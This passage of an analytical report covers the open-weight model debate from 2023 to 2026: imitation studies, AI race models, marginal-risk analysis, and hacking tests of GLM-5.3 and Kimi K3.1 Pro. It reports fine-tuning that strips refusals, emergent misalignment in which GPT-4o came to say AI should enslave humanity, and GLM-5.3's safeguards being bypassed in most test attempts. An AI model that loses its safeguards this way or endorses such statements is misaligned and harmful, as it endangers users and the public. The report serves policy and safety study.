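None of these tests could establish that the models were equal. With only 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's true share of wins could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%, even if the five judges were representative. Vicuna's developers described their own test as "fun and non-scientific". The test's percentages also make models look closer than they are. Plain LLaMA scored 74% of Vicuna's total, even though it often ignored instructions. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

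Dettmers and colleagues found further problems with the same test. GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first, so Guanaco's score was either 96.7% or 101.9% of ChatGPT's, depending on the order. GPT-4 also rated its own answers much more highly than human judges did. The human judges preferred Guanaco to ChatGPT on the 80 questions, but GPT-4 rated ChatGPT slightly higher on a larger set of 953. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that existing chatbot tests were not trustworthy.

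*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) more directly challenged the idea that the copies had caught up. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mainly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

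The results were very different on tests with known correct answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. One group of models was trained on the broad mixture of conversations, and the other on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the test.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
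|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

Broad imitation of ChatGPT made the models less accurate and did not improve their coding or general knowledge. They learned its style instead. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. An authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, became almost universal. In one example, the copy explained a technical method in confident, well-organised paragraphs, but the explanation was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge were unlikely to notice such errors.

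The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.4% on MMLU before it was fine-tuned into Guanaco and 62.2% afterwards. Fine-tuning made it a much better chatbot without giving it more knowledge, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

In the study, targeted imitation still closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT for the larger model, which is enough to matter to a business or a criminal that needs a model for one task. The copies also picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals and produced less toxic text as a result. Gudibande and colleagues warned that their methods of collecting data were simple and that better ones might work, as distillation later did for DeepSeek.

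The most effective improvement in the study was a larger base model. If this result holds more widely, Meta contributed far more to the abilities of Alpaca and Vicuna than their developers did, and LLaMA's release and leak mattered more than the few hundred dollars of fine-tuning that followed. The low cost of fine-tuning explains why the derivatives appeared so quickly.

### The senators' letter and the Llama 2 licence

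On 6 June 2023 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. The full letter, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), contains nine questions. Among other things, the senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, whether it had considered offering an API instead, and what would make it decide that a model was too capable to publish.

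The senators accepted that open models can help outsiders find and fix flaws, and can prevent a few companies from dominating the field, but they thought developers could respond to abuse more effectively when they kept control of a model. In one of their examples, ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a fraudster pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA wrote it. The example is a fair warning about what a leaked base model can do, but the comparison is uneven because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and LLaMA had no such training. The senators' criticism of the documentation was stronger. LLaMA's model card and paper included measurements of bias but little about misuse, and far less than OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

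The letter had no legal force, and Meta's next release was more open. On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, and allowed most businesses to use it for free. The licence included a policy that banned uses such as fraud and weapons development. Like OpenAI's terms, the licence also prohibited using the model's outputs to improve a competing language model. Companies whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, a condition that affected only a handful of its largest competitors. This condition protected Meta's business but did nothing to reduce misuse by small groups or individuals.

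In some ways, Meta took more care with Llama 2 than it had with LLaMA five months earlier. It published chat versions that it had trained to refuse harmful requests, and a guide for downstream developers. It also held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it hadn't had time for enough adversarial testing. But it published the base models as well, which had no trained refusals, and it disclosed less about its training data. The first LLaMA paper had listed each source and its share, while the Llama 2 paper described only a new mix of publicly available data.

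### A race with known abilities

Competition doesn't affect every developer equally, and economic models help to explain why. In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams try to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

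A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When another team wins safely, the losers receive 1 − e, where e measures hostility on a scale from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader's ability exceeds the second team's by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d.

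- Overtaking is worth about s − d to the rival, which is its chance of a safe victory.
- Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader wins safely times the value of that outcome to the rival.

The rival therefore overtakes if s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

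With a lead of d = 0.2 and complete hostility, e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If hostility falls to e = 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The rival could then win with a safety level of 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. At this level of hostility, a leader at least 0.4 ahead would take every precaution.

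More competitors increase the danger because they tend to reduce the lead. If the abilities of n teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1). When teams are completely hostile to one another, the leader's average safety falls from 0.33 with two teams to 0.17 with five. According to *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also grows when taking risks matters more than skill and, surprisingly, when teams know more about one another. Public rankings of models provide some of this knowledge. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing a model's abilities, but not a reason to withhold an account of its safeguards.

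The formula gives one explanation for Google's behaviour. A company that believes it is far ahead has less reason to rush out a chatbot, and Google held back Meena. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders no longer believed they had that lead, and they accepted more risk. The formula's numbers don't apply to chatbots, because a bad answer from Bard was not a global catastrophe and no single prize ended the competition.

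The model also leaves out reputation, liability and business customers, all of which can make carelessness expensive for the company responsible. A small change shows how much they could matter. Suppose that the winner must pay a penalty, L, if its system proves unsafe. The rival then compares (s − d) − L(1 − s + d) with (1 − e)s, and the leader can choose

s = (L + (1 + L)d) / (L + e), again up to a maximum of 1.

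With d = 0.2, e = 1 and a penalty half as large as the prize, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.53. A penalty can be a court judgment, a damaged brand or the loss of a large customer. Microsoft faced such a penalty in 2016, when users provoked its chatbot Tay into racist replies and the company quickly withdrew it. Small teams with no brand and few assets have less to lose, though Stanford's handling of Alpaca shows that academic researchers can be careful even when they aren't selling anything.

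### When competitors can cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, liability law and regulation usually give companies reasons to make safe products. In AI, these reasons may be too weak, and competition can then lead every company to spend less on safety than it would like. They treat this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each fears being careful alone.

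In their account, cooperation is more likely when a company trusts that others will cooperate, gains from joint caution, and loses from joint carelessness. It is also more likely when the company would lose little by being careful while others rush, and gain little by rushing while others are careful.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a release for more testing. If both delay, each receives 4. If both rush, each receives 2. If only one rushes, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. If each expects the other to wait with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Waiting is better only if p is more than two-thirds. If an agreement raised the value of waiting alone from 0 to 1, waiting would be better whenever p was more than one-half. But if rushing alone were worth 5, neither developer would wait, even if it were certain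 that the other would.

Schillace's email describes a situation like the last one, in which a lead of a few weeks decides the long-term winner. If he was wrong, correcting that belief could have made companies more careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended correcting such misconceptions, along with joint research, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards. The 2022 joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs was a modest step in this direction, but it did not protect a company that waited while others rushed. The same was true of the public letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI.

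### Dividing the work between producer and specialist

A base-model producer's care over safety can depend on the specialists that adapt its model, as well as on its rivals. Producer and specialist may each leave safety work to the other. Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled this relationship in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) and added safety rules in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In both models, the two companies first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The producer then invests in the general model, and the specialist adapts it. In the 2025 model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

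In a simplified example, the producer contributes an amount of safety a at a cost of a², and the specialist contributes b at a cost of b². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals a + b, which the companies have agreed to split equally. Each company receives only half of the revenue its own safety work adds, so it maximizes its profit by contributing 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

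Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds that level, but the producer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even without help. If the producer contributes nothing, it saves more in costs than it loses in revenue.

| Rule | Producer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
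|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Producer must reach 0.5, and the finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. If the companies could renegotiate after learning of the rule, the specialist would demand a larger share of the revenue, leaving the producer less room to drop its own work, and fewer standards would backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari include such bargaining and still find the effect in a wide range of settings.

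The last row illustrates their other main result, that stronger rules on both companies can leave both better off. Each would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule that binds both. This is a reason to regulate base models as well as their uses, provided that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard, as their model assumes. The model also leaves out competing producers, damage to a company's reputation that carries over to its other products, and lawsuits by people who are harmed.

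The bargaining model fits hosted services and commercial licences better than leaked or freely downloadable weights. Stanford built Alpaca without a revenue agreement with Meta, and anyone who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan had no agreement with Meta at all.

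## The dispute over publishing weights and tests of safeguards, 2023–2026

Within months of Llama 2's release, researchers were arguing over whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their strongest models. At first they relied mostly on predictions and comparisons with older technologies. By late 2026 they also had tests of what open-weight models could do and how well safeguards survived fine-tuning.

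### Two views of open weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that publishing models had so far done more good than harm, and thought existing models were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They were concerned about models likely to appear soon, which might match or outperform people at a broad range of mental tasks. Such a model could help amateurs obtain biological weapons or help criminals attack critical infrastructure.

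Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software. When programmers publish their code, other people find flaws and someone issues a fix, so openness usually helps defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for very capable models. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix. Even when the developer has one, nobody can make downstream developers install it, and malicious users have an incentive to keep the flawed version. Attackers who have the weights can also disable safeguards and look for weaknesses that would be hard to discover through an API.

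Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They wanted developers to assess both what a model did at release and what other people could modify it to do. Where the risk was high, a developer could use staged release or give researchers and auditors structured access, though they acknowledged that these alternatives also had shortcomings. They expected some developers to ignore voluntary standards, and recommended that governments prepare to enforce them through liability law, licensing or fines.

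Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave more weight to the benefits. Its 25 authors included many academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla, which all publish or promote open models. The benefits they described include savings for start-ups, which can download weights instead of training a model themselves. Training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in February 2024. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone. Researchers can examine the weights and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Downstream developers can decide for themselves what a model should and shouldn't do, instead of accepting one company's rules.

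Kapoor and colleagues qualified several of these claims. Developers who publish weights don't see how people use them, so they miss the feedback that hosts use to improve their models. Weights without training data are not enough for some kinds of research. Open models are unlikely to reduce the market power of the companies that make AI processors. Kapoor and colleagues also argued that customisation makes products less uniform, and so less likely to fail in the same way. This argument seems weaker than the rest, because derivative models keep many of their base model's defects.

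The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil-liberties group, interviewed developers who complained that hosts often changed their interfaces, model versions and terms of service, which made it hard to keep a product stable or write a contract with a client. CDT also cited a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. The economic comparison with software can hold even if Seger and colleagues are right about security, because a free model can save companies money and still favour attackers.

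Both groups accepted that a developer can't take back published weights, and both wanted better evidence, but they disagreed about what to do until they had it. Seger and colleagues thought the possible harm was large enough to justify holding some models back. Kapoor and colleagues wanted critics to show how much harm a release would add.

### Marginal risk, worked through for phishing

Kapoor and colleagues based their method on marginal risk, which OpenAI had already considered for the medium-sized GPT-2. They compared open models with both closed models and older tools. Some of the researchers had urged this comparison in a Stanford policy brief in December 2023, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Their 2024 paper divided the analysis into six steps and checked which steps seven earlier studies, each of a different threat, had completed.

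One was Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends emails that appear to be written personally to the victim.

| Step | What an analyst needs to establish about phishing | Did Hazell's study do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would send the emails, and how | Yes: low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm phishing does without open-weight models | Partly: examples of successful scams, but no overall estimate |
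| Existing defences | How well email services and operating systems already stop it | No: a brief discussion, with little on how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Whether open-weight models help scammers get past those defences | No |
| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt, for example with AI filters | Partly: some AI defences, but not how robust they are |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer depends on, such as the cost of writing emails without AI | No |

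A calculation with invented figures shows why the missing steps matter. A phishing gang's takings are roughly

takings = emails sent × share that reach an inbox × share of readers who pay × average loss

Suppose the gang sends 100,000 emails a month, filters let 5% through, and 0.2% of the people who receive one pay $500 each. The gang takes $5,000 a month from 10 victims. If an open-weight model then writes more convincing emails and the share who pay rises to 0.3%, the gang takes $7,500 from 15 victims, so the release has added $2,500 a month.

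If the gang could have used a hosted model instead, and the host would have caught half of such gangs, average takings without the release would have been $6,250, so the release adds only $1,250. If email services respond by letting through 3% of the emails instead of 5%, takings fall to $4,500, which is less than before the release. But if the model lets the gang send twice as many emails and the filters don't improve, takings rise to $15,000. An experiment showing that a model writes persuasive scams is therefore weak evidence about marginal risk unless someone also measures what else the gang could have used, how filters respond and how many emails the gang sends.

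Only one of the seven studies completed every step. It dealt with computer-generated sexual images of children and showed that offenders made most of them with models derived from Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks was incomplete because it didn't identify particular attackers or compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get around hosts' safeguards too.

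They then applied the method to two threats. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, there were documented victims, and nobody could withdraw the models. They judged the marginal risk to be low for programs that search software for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model for this purpose. They stated two assumptions behind this judgment, both of which came into question in 2026: that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

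The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess a threat that nobody has thought of, as its designers acknowledged. Each release also changes what the next one is compared with. If twelve releases in a row each add 5% to a risk, none of them looks alarming, but together they raise it by about 80%.

### The US government's answer

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 asked the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and to recommend how the government should respond. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, invited public comments in February 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) replied that broad regulation based on speculative risks could sacrifice substantial benefits, and that some restrictions might conflict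 with the constitutional protection of free speech.

The NTIA answered in July 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights for now, because there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence about models' abilities and risks, decide in advance what would be cause for concern, and stay ready to act. This was close to Kapoor and colleagues' position on the evidence, but it left room for the restrictions that Seger and colleagues expected to be necessary.

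Monitoring is less suited to published weights than to technology that can be withdrawn. Unless testers see a model before its release, their findings can only inform decisions about later models. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since tested prominent open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese developer Z.AI released the model, by which time anyone could have downloaded the weights.

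### Safeguards that weaken by accident

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals through further training. Further training can also weaken those refusals when developers don't intend it to.

In a 2023 study that Kapoor and colleagues cite, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on ordinary instruction data, including the examples that Stanford had generated for Alpaca. After training on the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31% of a set of harmful requests, up from 5.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 did so for 16%, up from 0.3%. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it.

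A likely reason is that helpful examples nearly always show the model doing what the user asks. Training on thousands of them strengthens compliance without training the model to refuse. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning usually leaves existing abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which is easy to disturb. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers, it gave dangerous advice or made statements such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never did so on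 these questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. That model showed almost none of the broad misbehaviour. The difference seems to depend on whether the examples imply that the assistant is malicious, as deceiving a user does. The model trained on hidden flaws still refused many harmful requests, so its fault was different from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues had measured. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect. The effect was weaker on a broader set of questions and in most of the open-weight models the researchers tried.

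Companies can easily miss both kinds of damage. A travel agency that fine-tunes a chatbot on booking conversations will probably test it on bookings, where it may perform well. The agency may not know that the safety results in the base model's documentation no longer describe its version. It would need to repeat the original safety tests and add questions unrelated to travel. Hosted models are vulnerable too, since Qi and Betley both damaged OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service.

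### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If refusals are fragile because the model still has the underlying ability, a developer can try to prevent the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this approach for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only which documents they left out.

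Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches for terms from a specialised list and passes documents with no more than an occasional match, about 92% of the pretraining collection. A small language model then sorts the remaining documents into dangerous material and ordinary biology. This second stage took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those for the final phase. Word lists had removed a lot of harmless text from C4, but here the models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

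O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining could withstand. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

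This is the best evidence so far that an open-weight model can keep a safeguard after release. However, the 300 million tokens amount to only about 0.05% of the text used to train the models, and a determined attacker could collect more. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped with that weakness, but no combination withstood every attack tested. The models were also small and had no chat training. A larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

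Only the developer of a base model can easily use this defence, because it has to be applied before pretraining. A downstream developer who inherits an unfiltered model would have to repeat pretraining. This strengthens the case for putting some safety duties on base-model developers.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) instead describes tests on versions that OpenAI had made as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars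 to spend on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Seger and colleagues had asked for this kind of assessment two years earlier.

OpenAI compared the biology version with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model at that level gives amateurs meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. The worst-case gpt-oss also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

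Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They had not tried to make the competing models equally dangerous, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the tests measured answers to questions, not what an amateur could do in a laboratory. The company was also already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High risk in biology, and a model that falls below the threshold from that spring can be close to the one from that summer.

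OpenAI had used a filter against hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut had little effect: o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, was trained on the full datasets and did about as well on the biology tests. This doesn't contradict the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on their subject from the training data of much smaller models. Most facts in a large collection appear many times, and a model trained on half the copies can still learn them.

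### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Hacking is harder to filter out than the biology of dangerous pathogens, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered first through its apps and API, with the weights due by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. The company compared four models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

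| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the rest of the new training added over K3. Moonshot met its own standard, since DeepSeek's model scored higher. But the release still gave the public a far better hacking tool than K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 already assisted with offensive tasks without objecting.

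In August 2026 Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published them under a permissive licence. In September researchers at Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the results. On a test of building complete attacks from known flaws in a browser component, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4 and Mythos Preview 6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.3's predecessor had completed none of the harder tasks.

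The models' safeguards differed much more than their abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3's protections failed in 64% to 100% of attempts in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same approaches never worked against the protected Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious users could do.

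Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that free competitors are dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model that succeeds only once in several attempts isn't reliable, but it may still be useful to an attacker who can easily retry.

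Defenders also benefit. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach it had suffered, after leading American models had refused to help because of safeguards meant to stop criminals. Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with one of its models, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used GLM-5.3 once they had the weights.

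So far there is little sign of serious harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that the case for a ban had weakened because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that criminals weren't using the model, because they rarely announce which tools they use and Z.AI keeps no logs for copies on other people's machines. OpenAI's monitoring of online forums in 2019 had a similar limitation.

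### Marginal risk when open-weight models are only months behind

Kapoor and colleagues' method has held up better than their 2024 conclusion about software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low partly because open-weight models could do little that existing tools couldn't. GLM-5.3 adds risk by both of their comparisons, because it can complete attacks that its open-weight predecessor couldn't and lacks the effective safeguards that hosts place around closed models of similar ability. The assumption that defenders will have better tools now holds only for a limited time after each advance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

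Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether people are judging one release or the whole practice of publishing weights. Suppose a model would cause $10 million of harm a month in its first year, and a competitor will publish an equally capable one three months later. A developer who withholds the model prevents about $30 million of harm. If every developer waited a year, they would prevent about $120 million. Each company can truthfully tell its critics that its own release adds little harm, because the others will soon catch up. This is the collective action problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described.

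Some people think the practice can no longer be stopped. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that governments can't reserve powerful hacking abilities for well-behaved users. If so, the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent are most useful for finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. The benefit depends on how quickly software owners install the fixes, and a shorter gap between releases gives them less time.

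Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, found that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint. They also propose basing a model's scrutiny on its distance from the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. But distance from the best closed models is a poor guide by itself. GLM-5.3 could build working attacks even though it was months behind those models, which had become stronger still. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities, like OpenAI's High level, would account for this, though developers would have to agree on where to set it.

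The benefits of open weights have also become more important as closed models have improved, since a few companies control access to those models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger, who had led the 2023 case for caution, now considers preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. That argument doesn't require developers to publish every model immediately. The evidence gives little reason to hold back the weights of the many models well below the level of GLM-5.3. For models at or above that level, Seger and colleagues' advice to wait at first has much better support than it had in 2023. Defenders would probably need months to fix the vulnerabilities such a model can find, but Z.ai waited two weeks.

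## How adapted models spread and how they are documented, 2022–2026

The effects of a published model depend partly on who adapts it and on whether copies include its warnings and licence terms. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where each model has its own repository, a folder containing the weights, some structured labels and usually a model card. Because the repositories are public, researchers can count them and follow the links between them.

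### Millions of models, most of them little used

On 1 October 2022 Hugging Face held 74,970 model repositories, according to *What's documented in AI?* By 2026 it held 2,942,466, about 39 times as many, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). Developers created about 100,000 repositories in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025. The totals include image, speech and other models as well as language models.

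Few of these models have many users. Of those that Erfan and colleagues counted, only 97,940, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) excluded recent uploads and small repositories, which often contain no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909, about 7%, had two or more "likes" from users.

A repository may hold a failed experiment or a copy of another repository's weights in a different file format. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, therefore leaves out derivative models with five or fewer downloads and copies converted for use on personal computers. Counts of repositories and downloads also miss a great deal of use, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own machines has no reason to upload the result, and one download can serve a million customers.

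Some downloads involve no user. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically fetches a small version of Meta's OPT whenever its developers test their code. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this with Hugging Face's internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day, and for many comparisons they ignored downloads of models more than a year old. They still call downloads a proxy for use that shows trends better than exact shares.

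### Rebuilding a family tree

A developer who uploads a derivative model can label it with its parent and the kind of change: fine-tuning, an adapter, a merge, or quantisation, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these labels for 1.86 million models. Each label links a parent to a child, and models connected by these links form a family. The researchers compared the licence, languages and model card of the parent and child in each link.

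IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family of 147 models. The base model has 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but their descendants bring the family to five generations.

Some model families run to nearly 40 generations, although long chains are rare. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent. Of these, 40,922 (21%) also have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) have a great-grandparent. Most people who fine-tune a model seem to start from the original, so a warning about a base model usually has to be passed along only one step to reach them.

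The real chains may be longer, because the parent label is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the platform name no parent. Some of these models have no parent, but others are derivatives whose makers left the label blank. A family tree built from these labels also doesn't record distillation.

### What changes between parent and child

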